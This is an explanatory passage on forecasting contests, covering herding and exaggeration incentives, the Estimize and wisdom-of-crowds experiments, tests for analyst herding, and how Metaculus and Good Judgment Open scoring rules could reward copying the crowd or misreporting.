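If η is very large, the contestant with the highest score almost always wins, and the old distortions return. If η is small, a contestant's chance of winning changes almost in proportion to her score on any one question, so a nearly honest report is best. Frongillo and colleagues prove that for η below 1/4, any report further than 4η from her belief gives her a lower chance of winning than some other report, whatever her rivals do.

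The table shows how many questions are enough, according to their proofs, for a 95% chance of selecting a forecaster whose expected Brier score is within 0.1 of the best.

| Method | 100 forecasters | 1,000 forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins, if everyone is honest | 1,520 | 1,980 |
| I-ELF | 444,000 | 5.6 million |
| Multiplicative weights | 166,000 | 212,000 |

Multiplicative weights scales much better with the number of forecasters, but 166,000 questions is still far more than any ordinary contest has. The 2017 Kaggle contest had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 questions. The guarantee requires η = 0.0025, which keeps reports within one percentage point of beliefs. At that setting, someone who beats a rival by 0.1 per question over 1,000 questions is only 28% more likely to win. These figures are upper limits, so fewer questions may be enough in practice. But a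 margin of 0.1 is generous, since the researcher in the earlier example beat the copier by only 0.04.

The proof for multiplicative weights also assumes that contestants would not change their beliefs if they saw their rivals' forecasts. That assumption does not suit a site that shows the crowd median. Monroe and colleagues report that organizers rarely use either method.

Both methods are designed to select the contestant with the most accurate beliefs. If a public crowd forecast is better than anyone's own work, that contestant may be someone who trusts the crowd and repeats its forecast, so neither method distinguishes contestants who copy from those who do their own research.

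### When reputation and prizes both matter

Many professional forecasters want both to look well informed and to be ranked first. Marinovic and colleagues model this by multiplying a reputation payoff by a contest payoff, each raised to a power that reflects its importance. Suppose that the prior and the signal in the growth example each have a standard deviation of one percentage point. Solving the model gives these forecasts:

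| Weight on reputation | Weight on contest | Forecast (honest forecast is 3%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 3.24% |
| 20% | 80% | 3.00% |
| 33% | 67% | 2.73% |

Forecasters are honest only if the two distortions cancel exactly, which in this example happens when reputation has a weight of 20%. They herd if reputation has more weight than that, and exaggerate if it has less and the contest has more.

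Forecasters are most likely to herd when clients or employers judge them by how good their private information seems and take their forecasts at face value. They are most likely to exaggerate when only first place wins a prize and the contest is close, or when they are behind. A contestant who is far ahead may herd even when only first place wins a prize. An organizer who wants to avoid both herding and exaggeration can pay every forecaster her own proper score or run a lottery like ELF.

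## What happens when forecasters can see the consensus: experiments and records

Forecasters who can see the crowd's forecast usually move towards it. In the experiments described here, this tended to make individual forecasts more accurate, but the crowd's average usually became less accurate on a site for forecasting company earnings and more accurate in a set of estimation games. Records of forecasts by professionals, who have more at stake than participants in experiments, give conflicting evidence of herding and exaggeration.

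### The Estimize study

Estimize, a website founded in 2011, lets anyone forecast the quarterly earnings per share of listed companies. Before forecasting, a user could open a page that showed the average Wall Street forecast, the average Estimize forecast and every individual Estimize forecast. The site logged who opened this page and when. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, used the logs to study 38,115 forecasts of 2,147 earnings announcements between March 2012 and March 2015. A third of the 2,516 forecasters were financial professionals, and many of the others were students or worked in information technology.

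For a typical announcement, users made about 36% of forecasts after looking at the page. These forecasts were about 0.7 cents closer to actual earnings than other forecasts of the same announcement, or about 0.3 cents closer after adjusting for differences between users.

However, the average forecast was less accurate when more people had looked. Da and Huang estimate that its error would be 3.8 cents larger if everyone looked than if nobody did, while the median error was only 3 cents. The estimate falls to 0.8 cents when they compare the error with the Wall Street average's error, to account for some companies being harder to forecast than others. For each announcement, they also compared the average of the forecasts made after looking with the average of the rest. The average of the rest was more accurate 59% of the time, but it usually included more forecasts, which gave it an advantage.

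Da and Huang call any weight on other people's forecasts "herding", so their term includes reasonable updating. Their estimates imply that users who had not looked at the crowd's forecast gave their private information about 74% more weight than would have made their own forecasts most accurate, compared with about 18% more for users who had looked. Looking therefore moved users closer to the forecasts that were individually best for them.

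These comparisons have a weakness, because users with little information of their own may have been more likely to look. Da and Huang therefore ran an experiment with Estimize in 2015. For randomly chosen stocks, the site hid the current Estimize forecasts from randomly chosen users until they had entered their own. These "blind" users could still see another reference forecast, the Wall Street average. Da and Huang paired each blind forecast with the one made closest in time by a user who could see everything. They kept the 103 announcements with at least 15 pairs.

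Users who could see the consensus were again slightly more accurate individually, by about 0.2 cents, and their forecasts were 11% less spread out. But the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of theirs for 62 of the 103 announcements. A one-tailed sign test on that count gives a p-value of about 0.02, much weaker evidence than the value below 0.0001 that Da and Huang report.

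After forecasting blind, users could see the full page and revise. In a pilot with 13 announcements, the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised forecasts ten times, less accurate twice and equally accurate once. In the ten cases where the blind average was more accurate, the differences were small and totaled 3.2 cents. In the two cases where it was less accurate, the differences also totaled 3.2 cents, nearly all from one company, Gilead, so blind forecasting did not reduce the total error.

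The results persuaded Estimize to hide other users' forecasts from everyone until they had entered their own, starting in November 2015. The company wrote on its blog that it was "floored by the results," according to WashU's *Research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019). It told users that their forecasts might be less accurate than the average of their peers, but would help build a better consensus.

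The Estimize average beat the Wall Street average 56.7% of the time before the experiment and 64.1% of the time after the switch, for the same stocks. The improvement was smaller, from 62.4% to 66.7%, where more than 30 people had made forecasts. No stocks were left on the old system for comparison, so other changes to the site or its users may have contributed.

### Why better forecasts can make a worse average

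Suppose a company will earn 100 cents per share. Four forecasters research it independently and arrive at 108, 96, 104 and 92 cents. The first publishes her forecast, and each of the others sees it before publishing. They consider her research as reliable as their own, so each reports the midpoint between her forecast and their own estimate.

| | Independent forecasts | Forecasts after seeing the first |
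|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 108 | 108 |
| Second forecaster | 96 | 102 |
| Third forecaster | 104 | 106 |
| Fourth forecaster | 92 | 100 |
| Average forecast | 100 | 104 |
| Average squared error of individuals | 40 | 26 |
| Variance of the forecasts | 40 | 10 |
| Squared error of the average forecast | 0 | 16 |

The individual forecasts improve overall, but their average gets worse. The independent errors were +8, −4, +4 and −8, which cancel out. After the other three forecasters see the first forecast, their forecasts contain some of its +8 error, so the errors no longer cancel.

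In the last three rows, the squared error of the average equals the average squared error minus the variance. This is the same identity that gives copiers a sure gain under peer-relative scores. Seeing the first forecast reduces the average squared error by 14 but the variance by 30. Da and Huang found the same pattern on Estimize, where forecasts made after seeing other people's forecasts were individually more accurate but less varied.

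The result holds even when the independent average is not exactly right, as is usually the case. If the four errors are independent, centred on zero and equally large on average, seeing the first forecast reduces the expected squared error of individual forecasts by 37.5%. It raises the expected squared error of their average by 75%, because the first forecaster's research has a weight of 62.5% in the average instead of 25%.

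Everyone in this example reports an honest belief, so a proper scoring rule would not prevent the harm. Readers of a real site cannot easily correct for it, because they rarely know how much weight each person gave to the crowd's forecast.

### Two experiments with conflicting conclusions

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested how seeing other people's answers affected 144 students in Zurich. In groups of 12, the students answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006, five times each in a row. Between rounds, they saw the group's average answer on two questions, everyone's answers on another two, and nothing on the remaining two. An answer within 10% of the truth earned 1.40 Swiss francs, and less accurate answers earned less or nothing.

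Students who saw others' answers gave more similar answers and became more confident, but the group's collective answer did not become significantly more accurate. A range around the middle answer also had to include about one more answer on each side to contain the truth. Lorenz and colleagues concluded that even mild social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowds.

This conclusion concerns the loss of diversity and the false confidence that came with it. The error of the collective answer fell slightly. Since the variance also fell, the identity above implies that the individual answers must have become more accurate on average. Joshua Becker notes in his dissertation, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (2018), that a 2011 reanalysis by Farrell confirmed this.

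Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that seeing other answers can improve the average. Their participants estimated quantities from pictures, such as the number of sweets in a jar or the percentage of people wearing hats. They worked in groups of 40 and answered each question three times, with rewards for accuracy. Becker and colleagues arranged the groups in two ways:

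- In *decentralized* groups, each person saw the average answer of four others, and everyone had the same number of connections.
- In *centralized* groups, one person saw the average answer of the other 39, who saw only hers.

In the 13 decentralized groups, the average error of the group's mean fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations. It fell in 12 of the groups, even though the spread of answers shrank from 0.96 to 0.55. In the centralized groups, the central person dominated the result, and the group's answer was as likely to get worse as to improve.

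The four company forecasts show why it matters who sees whose forecast. If all four forecasters see the average of 100 and move halfway towards it, they report 104, 98, 102 and 96. The average is still 100 because nobody had more influence than anyone else. In the earlier example, the first forecaster influenced the other three but they did not influence her, so her error spread to their forecasts.

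When everyone has equal influence, the average can also improve if accurate people revise less than others. Suppose the company earns 104 cents. The forecaster who said 104 keeps her forecast, while the other three move halfway to the average of 100. The new average is 100.5, slightly closer to the truth. Becker and colleagues expected this effect because people who know more tend to be more confident in their own answers. In their decentralized groups, people with larger errors did tend to revise more.

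### Explaining the disagreement

Becker argues that the experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, which found no clear improvement, was too small to detect one. The shape of the network cannot explain the result, because the students all saw the same information about the whole group. As in the decentralized groups, nobody had a privileged position.

The questions also differed. Many of the Zurich students guessed far too low and a few guessed enormously too high. When they estimated Switzerland's population density, the ordinary mean of their first answers was 2,644 inhabitants per square kilometre, but the true figure was 184. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, which was 132, as the collective answer. The average shown to some students was the ordinary mean, which pulled their typically low answers up towards the truth. If most students had guessed too high, the same information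 would probably have made the collective answer worse.

Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralization the key network property governing the wisdom of crowds. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reply that the effect of centralization also depends on how people's initial answers are distributed. They base this on a reanalysis of four experiments with 2,885 participants. A result from one set of questions may therefore not apply to another, even if the same people see the same amount of information.

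Estimize differs from the decentralized groups in both respects. Its users forecast one after another, so early forecasts can influence later ones much more than the reverse. Da and Huang found that errors in early forecasts were more likely to persist when more people looked at the page shortly before an announcement. Users also relied more on the crowd when it included forecasts by influential users, such as those whose forecasts many others had viewed. These influential users could push the crowd in the wrong direction, and the final consensus tended to become less accurate when they forecast above the consensus on days the share price fell.

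The tasks also differ in the kind of error left to correct. Someone guessing the number of sweets in a jar can be wrong by a factor of ten, and may notice the mistake on seeing other people's answers. Estimize users already had a Wall Street average that was typically within a few cents. Their own contribution was often a small piece of information from working in an industry or using a company's products, which is easily lost when people move towards the crowd.

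The researchers in all three studies controlled what each participant could see, so they could measure the effect of seeing the consensus. But the stakes were small. A Zurich student could earn at most 42 francs from the questions, and Estimize offered its best forecasters public recognition and prizes such as an Apple watch. The studies are therefore weak evidence of how people forecast when their careers depend on it.

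### Testing professional forecasts for herding

Analysts at banks and brokerages have much more to gain or lose, but they can nearly always see the consensus, so there is no blind group to compare them with. Their forecasts may be similar because they imitate each other or because they all heard the same company announcement. Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, devised a test that allows for shared information by comparing forecasts with outcomes.

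The test starts from a definition of an unbiased forecast. If an analyst reports the median of her beliefs, she thinks that actual earnings are equally likely to be above or below her forecast. Suppose the consensus is 100 cents and her research leads her to expect 110 cents, with normally distributed uncertainty and a standard deviation of 10 cents. If her beliefs are accurate, the chance that her forecast turns out too high depends on how she reports them:

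| Behaviour | Forecast | Chance that it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Herding | 105 | 31% |
| Honest report | 110 | 50% |
| Exaggeration | 115 | 69% |

An analyst who expects earnings below the consensus is in the mirror-image position. If she herds, her forecast is too low less than half the time, and if she exaggerates, it is too low more than half the time. A researcher can therefore carry out the test in four steps:

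1. Compare each forecast with the consensus at the time the analyst made it.
2. Among forecasts above the consensus, find the share that were higher than actual earnings.
3. Among forecasts below the consensus, find the share that were lower than actual earnings.
4. Average the two shares.

In terms of conditional probabilities, the result is

S = ½ × [P(forecast > actual, given forecast > consensus) + P(forecast < actual, given forecast < consensus)].

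A value of one half means forecasts are not biased towards or away from the consensus. A lower value indicates herding, and a higher one indicates exaggeration.

Averaging the two probabilities prevents events that affect the whole industry from looking like herding or exaggeration. Suppose an unexpected recession lowers every company's earnings by 5 cents. Honest forecasts of 110 cents are then too high 69% of the time and honest forecasts of 90 cents are too low 31% of the time, so the average is still 50%. General optimism among analysts cancels out in the same way.

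Shared information does not produce a false finding of herding. If ten analysts read the same report and all honestly forecast 110 cents, each forecast will still be too high half the time.

### Evidence of exaggeration and herding

Bernhardt and colleagues found that the value for analysts' earnings forecasts was above one half, so the analysts exaggerated. In *Analysts’ Weighting of Private and Public Information*, Chen and Jiang used a regression and a method based on probabilities, and similarly found that analysts, on average, gave their private information more weight than was efficient, particularly when their forecasts were more favourable than the consensus.

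The regression relates the error of a forecast to its distance from the consensus. If forecasts above the consensus tend to be too high and those below it too low, analysts are moving too far from the consensus. The slope of the regression is

slope = 1 − (most accurate weight on private information ÷ actual weight).

Da and Huang found a slope of 0.18 across all Estimize forecasts, which they describe as similar to Chen and Jiang's result for Wall Street analysts. A slope of 0.18 means forecasters gave their private information about 22% too much weight.

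Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann applied the test of Bernhardt and colleagues to economists' forecasts of housing starts (the number of new homes on which builders begin work) and also found exaggeration. Allayioti and Garratt's results for exchange-rate forecasts were more mixed.

*Do Analysts Herd?* also found herding, in analysts' stock recommendations rather than their earnings forecasts. Share prices reacted more strongly to recommendations that moved away from the consensus than to those that moved towards it. This suggests that investors expect analysts to herd and treat a dissenting recommendation as more informative. Analysts were more likely to herd if they worked at larger brokerages or covered stocks on which analysts disagreed little.

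An analyst who moves towards the consensus may instead be catching up with information that investors already have. Prices would then react weakly even if her recommendation was honest. Recommendations may also encourage herding more than earnings forecasts do, because no later announcement shows exactly how far off a recommendation was.

*Do financial analysts herd* uses a test based on the spread of earnings forecasts. In its model, the spread shrinks as more analysts cover a company if they want to stay close to each other, and grows if they want to stand out. The results support strategic herding, contrary to those of Bernhardt and colleagues, whose test measures bias against actual earnings. The spread test depends more on whether its model describes analysts correctly, because it uses changes in the spread to infer their motives.

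A value above one half does not prove that analysts deliberately exaggerate, because overconfidence can produce the same forecasts and errors. An analyst who believes 110 cents may misreport her belief as 115 to attract attention, as in the models of prizes and reputation. She may also report 115 because she is overconfident in her research and believes that figure.

The test also cannot measure copying, because both probabilities exclude forecasts equal to the consensus. If an analyst has done no research and honestly reports 100 cents because everyone else does, only her colleagues' forecasts affect the result. A group of analysts could therefore show exaggeration on the test even if most of them were copying.

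Forecasters' reliance on the crowd is easier to measure when they report their beliefs both before and after seeing its forecast. Da and Huang had 104 such pairs of reports from the Estimize pilot. After seeing the crowd's forecast, these users put about half as much weight on their private information.

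## Copying on Metaculus and Good Judgment Open

Metaculus and Good Judgment Open are public forecasting sites whose members can usually see the crowd's forecast and copy it. Metaculus has changed its scoring several times, and under one of its early rules a program that copied the crowd could have won a tournament. It now limits copying mainly by hiding the crowd's forecast at first and, for some scores, by ignoring forecasts entered after the crowd's is revealed. Good Judgment Open compared its members with the crowd's median, so copying the median scored zero. However, its rule in 2021 had a flaw that could reward members for submitting forecasts far from what they believed.

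### Metaculus Points

Until late 2023, the main score on Metaculus was Metaculus Points. For a yes-or-no question, the formula was

points = a × (log score relative to 50%) + b × (betting score).

The first component was log₂(p/0.5) if the event happened and log₂((1 − p)/0.5) if it did not. The second was the result of a bet against every other forecaster, and lay between −2 and 2. Both weights grew with the number of forecasters, N:

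a = 45 + 15 × log₂(1 + N/30)
b = 30 × log₂(1 + N/30).

The rule was proper, but some forecasts earned points whatever happened. Any forecast other than 50% loses points on the first component under one of the two outcomes, so a sure gain required a betting score high enough to offset that loss. With 90 forecasters, for example, a is 75 and b is 60. A forecaster who reports 60% gets 19.7 points from the first component if the event happens and −24.1 if it does not. She is certain to gain if her betting score is above −0.33 when the event happens and above 0.40 when it does not. Bets against people who disagree with each other can achieve this, much as averaging other people's forecasts gives a sure gain under a peer-relative score.

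In early 2021, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considered using Metaculus forecasts in his weekly Covid roundup, but the scoring rule put him off. Ross Rheingans-Yoo wrote about the problem, and Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* summarizes the dispute. The critics didn't deny that the rule was proper, but objected that it gave people poor incentives when deciding whether to forecast and how hard to work. On many questions, a forecaster could be as wrong as possible and still gain points. Someone who spent one second on each of a thousand questions would therefore earn more points than someone who spent an hour researching one question. The same careless person would lose a lot of money on PredictIt, a betting market.

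*A Primer on the Metaculus Scoring Rule* (Aguirre, 2021), by Metaculus's founder, defended the system. By Astral Codex Ten's account, Aguirre argued that Metaculus becomes more useful as people make more predictions, so it made sense to award slightly more points than the site took away. Accurate forecasters would still earn many more points than careless ones. Astral Codex Ten adds that people who want points without doing any work do best to repeat the existing forecast, which leaves the crowd's forecast unchanged. But a thousand copies can make that forecast look far more certain than it is. Astral Codex Ten called the defence somewhat reassuring, but reported still being discouraged from making careful forecasts that would earn less than copying.

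Sempere and Lawsen, one of whom ranked in the site's top 50, judged in 2021 that a newcomer who always entered the crowd's median forecast could reach the top 100 within a few months. They also found that at least one of the top ten had a worse record per question than the crowd, so that person's ranking must have come partly from answering many questions.

### The median-copying bot

Metaculus introduced a different rule for its prize tournaments in April 2021. It compared each forecast with the crowd's median, using what the site called the *Relative score*:

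Relative score = ln(her probability for the outcome ÷ the median's probability for the outcome).

Metaculus averaged this score over the life of a question and added up the results for all the questions. A copier of the median scored zero, as under any reference-relative score. But the prize money depended on a further formula, which Metaculus (2022) explains. Each forecaster's share of the pool was proportional to her *take*:

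take = coverage × exp(total Relative score).

*Coverage* is the fraction of the time that a forecaster had a forecast standing. A copier scored 0, so with full coverage her take was exp(0) = 1, and any positive take earned money.

The formula comes from Kelly betting, a method of choosing stakes so that a bettor's money grows as fast as possible in the long run. In effect, every forecaster starts with one unit of money and bets against the median on each question where she disagrees with it. A forecaster who says 80% when the median is 40% doubles her money if the event happens (0.8/0.4) and keeps a third of it if it does not (0.2/0.6). A forecaster who copies the median never bets, so she keeps her original unit. Most forecasters do worse than the median and lose part of theirs.

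Metaculus calculated that a simple bot copying the median forecast would have finished first in the Trade Signal Tournament and won around 15% of the prize pool. Ten such bots would have won about 64%, because the human forecasters' combined winnings would have been only about 5.7 times those of a single bot. Metaculus similarly warned that if the bot's owner shared it with ten friends, the bots would almost certainly take most of the pool.

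The exponential also weakened the incentive for honesty, because the take is not a proper score, although its logarithm is. Suppose the median is 50% and a forecaster with full coverage believes the probability is 60%. Her expected take is 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.04 if she is honest and about 1.20 if she reports 99%. Unless the outcome greatly affects the other forecasters' total, exaggerating gives her more prize money on average, though it is riskier than copying the median, which was a safe way to win money.

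### The hidden period

In November 2021, Metaculus began hiding the median for a *hidden period* at the start of tournament questions. Metaculus illustrates the effect with a tournament that has a $1,000 prize pool and three questions, each scheduled to stay open for four days. In the example, the site hides the median for the first two days, and a bot copies it after that.

One of the three questions is whether the Tokyo Olympics will be held in 2021, and they were. Forecaster B joins on the second day and forecasts 90% from then on. The median is 25% on the second day and 55% on the third and fourth, so B's daily Relative scores are 0, 1.28, 0.49 and 0.49, which average 0.57. The table shows the results for all three questions, first with every day counting towards coverage and then with only the hidden days counting.

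| Forecaster | Total Relative score | Coverage, all days | Prize | Coverage, hidden days only | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.23 | 83% | $108 | 100% | $149 |
| B | 1.85 | 75% | $779 | 67% | $799 |
| C | −0.89 | 67% | $45 | 67% | $52 |
| Bot | 0 | 42% | $68 | 0% | $0 |

In the first version, the bot's take is 0.42 out of a total of 6.14, so it wins $68. It would have won about twice as much if the site had shown the median from the beginning. In the second version, the bot has no forecast standing on any day that counts, so it wins nothing.

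By April 2022, every Metaculus tournament with a hidden period used the second version. A drawback of this rule was that it treated latecomers with real information the same way as the bot. A forecaster who found an important document on the third day and corrected the median would also have had zero coverage and won no prize.

A bot can get around the rule by entering 50% on every question while the median is hidden and switching to the median when it appears. This gives it full coverage, but it scores worse than informed forecasters at the start. Suppose the hidden median is 80% on each of 40 questions, 32 of the events happen, and the site hides the median for a quarter of each question's life. The bot's Relative scores then add up to −1.93, so its take falls from 1 to about 0.15.

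Metaculus tested this strategy on data from two tournaments, Trade Signal and the VA Lightning Round. It estimated that a hidden period covering 20–30% of each question's life would have put the bot in the bottom half of the rankings, with very little prize money. Metaculus called the analysis preliminary, and it covers only bots that start from an uninformed guess. A bot that copied a betting market's price during the hidden period would do much better.

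Metaculus chose to hide the median for only part of the time because it wants to give the public up-to-date forecasts. It could have prevented all copying of the median by never showing it, and the Estimize experiments suggest that this might also have made the average forecast more accurate.

### Baseline and Peer scores

Metaculus overhauled its scores again in late 2023. It replaced Metaculus Points with two separate scores and began to phase out the Relative score. The Baseline score compares a forecast with a fixed forecast of 50%:

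Baseline score = 100 × (log₂(her probability for the outcome) + 1).

The Peer score compares it with the other members' forecasts.

The Relative score had worked as intended, but members disliked it. Metaculus explains that the crowd's forecast is very hard to beat, so most forecasters had negative Relative scores. Many found this demoralizing, and it discouraged them from entering tournaments. Peer scores average zero across the members who answer a question, so many people have positive averages. Peer scores also do not depend on how Metaculus calculates the crowd's forecast. A better method of combining forecasts would have lowered everyone's Relative score, so Metaculus had been reluctant to adopt one.

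After the change, copying the median usually earns a positive score instead of zero. In the earlier example, three forecasters say 20%, 50% and 80%, so the median is 50%. Copying it earns a Relative score of zero but a Peer score of 14.9, whether or not the event happens. If the site hides the median for the first quarter of the question's life and the forecasts do not change, a copier who joins immediately afterwards still earns three-quarters of this, or 11.2 points. Copying the median does not guarantee a gain for every set of forecasts.

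Outside tournaments, the hidden period usually matters even less. In 2023, it lasted two to three days by default. On a question that stays open for a year, a copier who waits three days loses less than 1% of her score.

The Baseline score favours copiers even more, because Metaculus ranks members on its Baseline Accuracy leaderboard by the sum of their scores. A LessWrong reader asked whether people could collect endless points by entering the crowd's forecast on every question. Metaculus agreed that constant copying would earn a high Baseline Accuracy score, but said that hidden periods reduced the problem somewhat and that it would monitor members' behaviour and act if necessary.

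It was considering an accuracy measure that would leave out forecasts equal or very close to the crowd's. This would stop exact copies from counting, but it would also leave out forecasts from people who reached the same number through their own research. A copier could avoid the exclusion by moving her forecast just outside the margin, which would barely change her expected score.

The Peer Accuracy leaderboard uses an average, which gives copiers less reason to answer every question. A forecaster who averages 20 Peer points would lower her average if she copied the crowd and earned 10 on a question she knows nothing about. But averaging also discourages useful late forecasts. Metaculus gives the example of someone who has averaged 20 points over 40 questions, then joins another question halfway through and does just as well from then on. She scores zero for the first half, so she gets only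 10 points for that question and her average falls to about 19.8. Metaculus suggested weighting each score by how long the person's forecasts had stood, which would have kept her average at 20.

Luck also affects average scores, especially when they cover few questions. When Metaculus tried ranking members by their plain average Peer score, the leaders had answered fewer than five questions. When it required at least 30 answers, the leaders had between 30 and 40. It settled on adding imaginary questions with a score of zero for anyone who had answered fewer than 40, to bring their total to 40.

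In March 2024, Metaculus began using Peer scores for tournament prizes. Each forecaster's share of the pool is now proportional to the square of her total Peer score, or zero if the total is negative. If a copier averages 10 points per question and the best forecaster averages 30, the copier receives one-ninth as much money, instead of the one-third she would receive if prizes were proportional to the total. But squaring also rewards copying on more questions. If a copier earns the same score on each question, answering twice as many quadruples her prize relative to other forecasters' prizes.

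The new prize formula gives forecasters some reason to exaggerate, because squaring rewards large totals disproportionately. Metaculus describes the formula as essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions. Suppose a forecaster believes 80% on one question but reports 90%. The exaggeration lowers her expected total by 4.4 points but makes her total more variable. If other forecasters' claims on the prize pool stay about the same, exaggerating raises her expected prize when her expected total is below about 525 points and lowers it when her expected total is higher. A forecaster who already has many good results therefore has little to gain from a large misreport, though a small one can still raise her expected prize slightly.

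### Scoring forecasts at a single moment

The hidden period protects only the part of a score that comes from that period. In 2023, Metaculus considered a leaderboard that would use only each person's last forecast before the site revealed the median. Its scoring FAQ now includes *spot scores*, which use the forecast a member has standing at one specified time. By default, this is when the site reveals the crowd's forecast. The formula is otherwise the same, so a "spot Peer score" compares forecasts that people made without seeing the median.

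A spot score prevents people from gaining points by copying the median once it appears, but it also removes the reward for updating. Metaculus normally averages scores over time to encourage members to revise their forecasts when news arrives. With a spot score, a forecaster who reads an important report the next day gains nothing by revising her forecast. However, people who lack the time to follow the news can still show good judgement.

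Metaculus also considered ranking people only by the forecasts they had standing 10% of the way through a question's life. This would give them longer to enter a forecast, but the median might already be visible by then, and a copier could enter it just before the deadline.

The prediction contest that the blog Astral Codex Ten holds with Metaculus also ranks entrants by their forecasts on a single date. For the *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, entrants had to submit forecasts by 17 January. Metaculus then took a snapshot of all standing forecasts and used it to rank entrants and divide a $10,000 prize pool. Entrants could update their forecasts during the year, but later forecasts counted only towards the site's ordinary leaderboards. People could also enter bots, which can copy forecasts on every question with almost no work from their owners.

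A snapshot stops entrants from copying the crowd's later forecasts, which are more accurate because they reflect a year of news. Entrants can still copy what they see on the last day, so an organizer who wants independent forecasts also has to hide the crowd's median until the snapshot. Even then, entrants can copy a market price from another site.

### Scoring against the median on Good Judgment Open

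Good Judgment Open, which uses software from Cultivate Labs, identifies candidates for the title of Superforecaster. In 2021, members could qualify by finishing in the top 2% and making more than 100 forecasts. The site's Relative Brier score compared each member's Brier score with the crowd's, and members gained points on each day they did better.

Ben Roesch, a developer at Cultivate Labs, defended this system in the comments on a forum post by Lawsen and Sempere, arguing that it makes copying pointless. Someone who does not forecast gets no score, which is effectively the median's score, and someone who copies the crowd gets the same result. People therefore have a reason to answer a question only when they think they can improve on the crowd. The system also rewards people who are right early, because they collect points for more days.

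Sempere and Lawsen prove that copying beats abstaining if the site subtracts the average of the other members' scores, which is the sure gain described earlier. The argument does not work if the site subtracts the median score. On a yes-or-no question, higher forecasts get better Brier scores if the event happens and worse ones if it does not. With an odd number of forecasters, the median score therefore belongs to the median forecast in both cases. For example, if the forecasts are 20%, 50% and 80%, the median score is 0.25 whether or not the event happens. Someone who copies the median forecast also scores 0.25, so subtracting the median score leaves them with zero.

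The Relative score in Metaculus's early tournaments also gave copiers zero, but the bot could still have won money because Metaculus converted a zero into a take of 1, which earned a share of the prize pool. On Good Judgment Open, a zero added nothing to a member's points. A copier there could still use easy forecasts to reach the minimum of 100, but she would need points from elsewhere to finish in the top 2%.

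A drawback of scoring against the crowd is that it offers little reward for correcting small errors that matter. Sempere's example is a question about whether China's Three Gorges Dam would fail before October 2020. If the crowd says 3% and a forecaster knows the chance is practically zero, correcting it improves on the crowd's Brier score by only 0.0009. Forecasters who want a high average would do better to skip the question. If the site adds up scores, they gain a little by answering, but it may not be worth the time. In some experiments on another platform, organizers multiplied the score on important questions to make small corrections worthwhile.

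### The flaw in Good Judgment Open's rule

Sempere and Lawsen also proved that Good Judgment Open's version of the Brier score was improper when questions could resolve early. The site averaged a forecaster's score over the time a question actually stayed open, rather than the time it was scheduled to stay open. If a question scheduled for 100 days resolved after 10, those 10 days together counted as much as the full 100 would have.

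In their main example, an event has a 10% chance of happening two weeks after a question opens. If it does not happen then, it will not happen at all, but the question will stay open for a full year. A forecaster reports p for the first two weeks and 0% after that. If the event happens, the question closes, and her average Brier score is (1 − p)². If it does not, the first two weeks make up only 2/52 of the year, so her average is (2/52)p². She therefore expects

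0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p².

Setting the derivative to zero gives p = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52), or about 74%. A report of 74% has an expected score of 0.026, much better than the 0.081 expected from an honest report of 10%. Exaggerating improves the expected score because a high early forecast counts heavily if it turns out to be right and hardly at all if it is wrong.

Subtracting the crowd's score does not fix this, because the forecaster cannot affect that score. It can even lead an honest person to copy a forecast she knows is wrong. If the crowd has already moved to 74%, someone who reports her true belief of 10% expects to score 0.056 worse than the crowd. She would score zero by copying the crowd or not forecasting.

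The misreport can be even larger when the early period is a smaller share of the total. For a 1% chance that an event will happen on the first day of a two-year question, Sempere and Lawsen calculate that a forecaster should report 99.86%. This appears to be an arithmetic slip, as their formula gives about 88%. But they are right that the best report approaches 100% as the early period's share shrinks, however small the true chance is.

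Sempere and Lawsen suggest that forecasters may have responded to this incentive on a question about whether Thailand's prime minister, Prayut Chan-o-cha, would leave office before 23 April 2021. The crowd's early probability was higher than simple models of the passing of time would suggest. Sempere and Lawsen do not think that forecasters were exaggerating deliberately. Members may have learned that high early forecasts scored well, or the people who made such forecasts may have risen in the rankings. A single question is weak evidence for either explanation, since the crowd may just have overestimated the chance that he would leave.

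The remedy is to divide by the full scheduled length of the question, even if it resolves early. In the first example, the first two weeks then have a weight of 2/52 under either outcome, and 10% is again the best report. Metaculus already did this, and illustrates the benefit with the example of a worker who has a 20% chance of losing his job this week and, if he keeps it, a 5% chance of losing it at the end of the year. Without the correction, his expected Baseline score is 36 if he is honest and 68 if he says 99% in the first week. With the correction, it is 56 if he is honest and 48 if he exaggerates. The drawback is that people who are right about an event that happens early receive surprisingly small scores, and new members often ask Metaculus why.

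The company behind Good Judgment Open told Sempere and Lawsen that it had raised the flaw during an earlier forecasting programme run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, but that the other participants had voted not to correct it. The company also said that its Superforecasters' private platform used a proper scoring rule.

### Should a site reward deference?

A forecaster who accepts the crowd's view because she thinks others know more is exercising judgement, and she also has to decide how much weight to give that view. Most people who disagree strongly with a good crowd are wrong, so knowing when to defer makes someone a better forecaster. Spot scores don't measure this skill because they count only the forecast she held before the site revealed the median.

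Deference may also benefit readers. Another commenter on the forum post by Lawsen and Sempere pointed out that a person who correctly agrees with the crowd makes the crowd's forecast more robust to bad predictions, but gets no points for it. Suppose nine careful forecasters say 70% and a careless newcomer says 10%. Their mean falls to 64%. If ninety others had agreed with the nine, it would have fallen only to 69.4%. The same commenter worried that people would learn to disagree under a rule that gives no points for agreement. Forecasters may confuse "I gain if I am right and the crowd is wrong" with "I gain if I disagree with the crowd". Another participant replied that forecasters would eventually unlearn this mistake under a proper rule, since disagreeing without information loses points on average.

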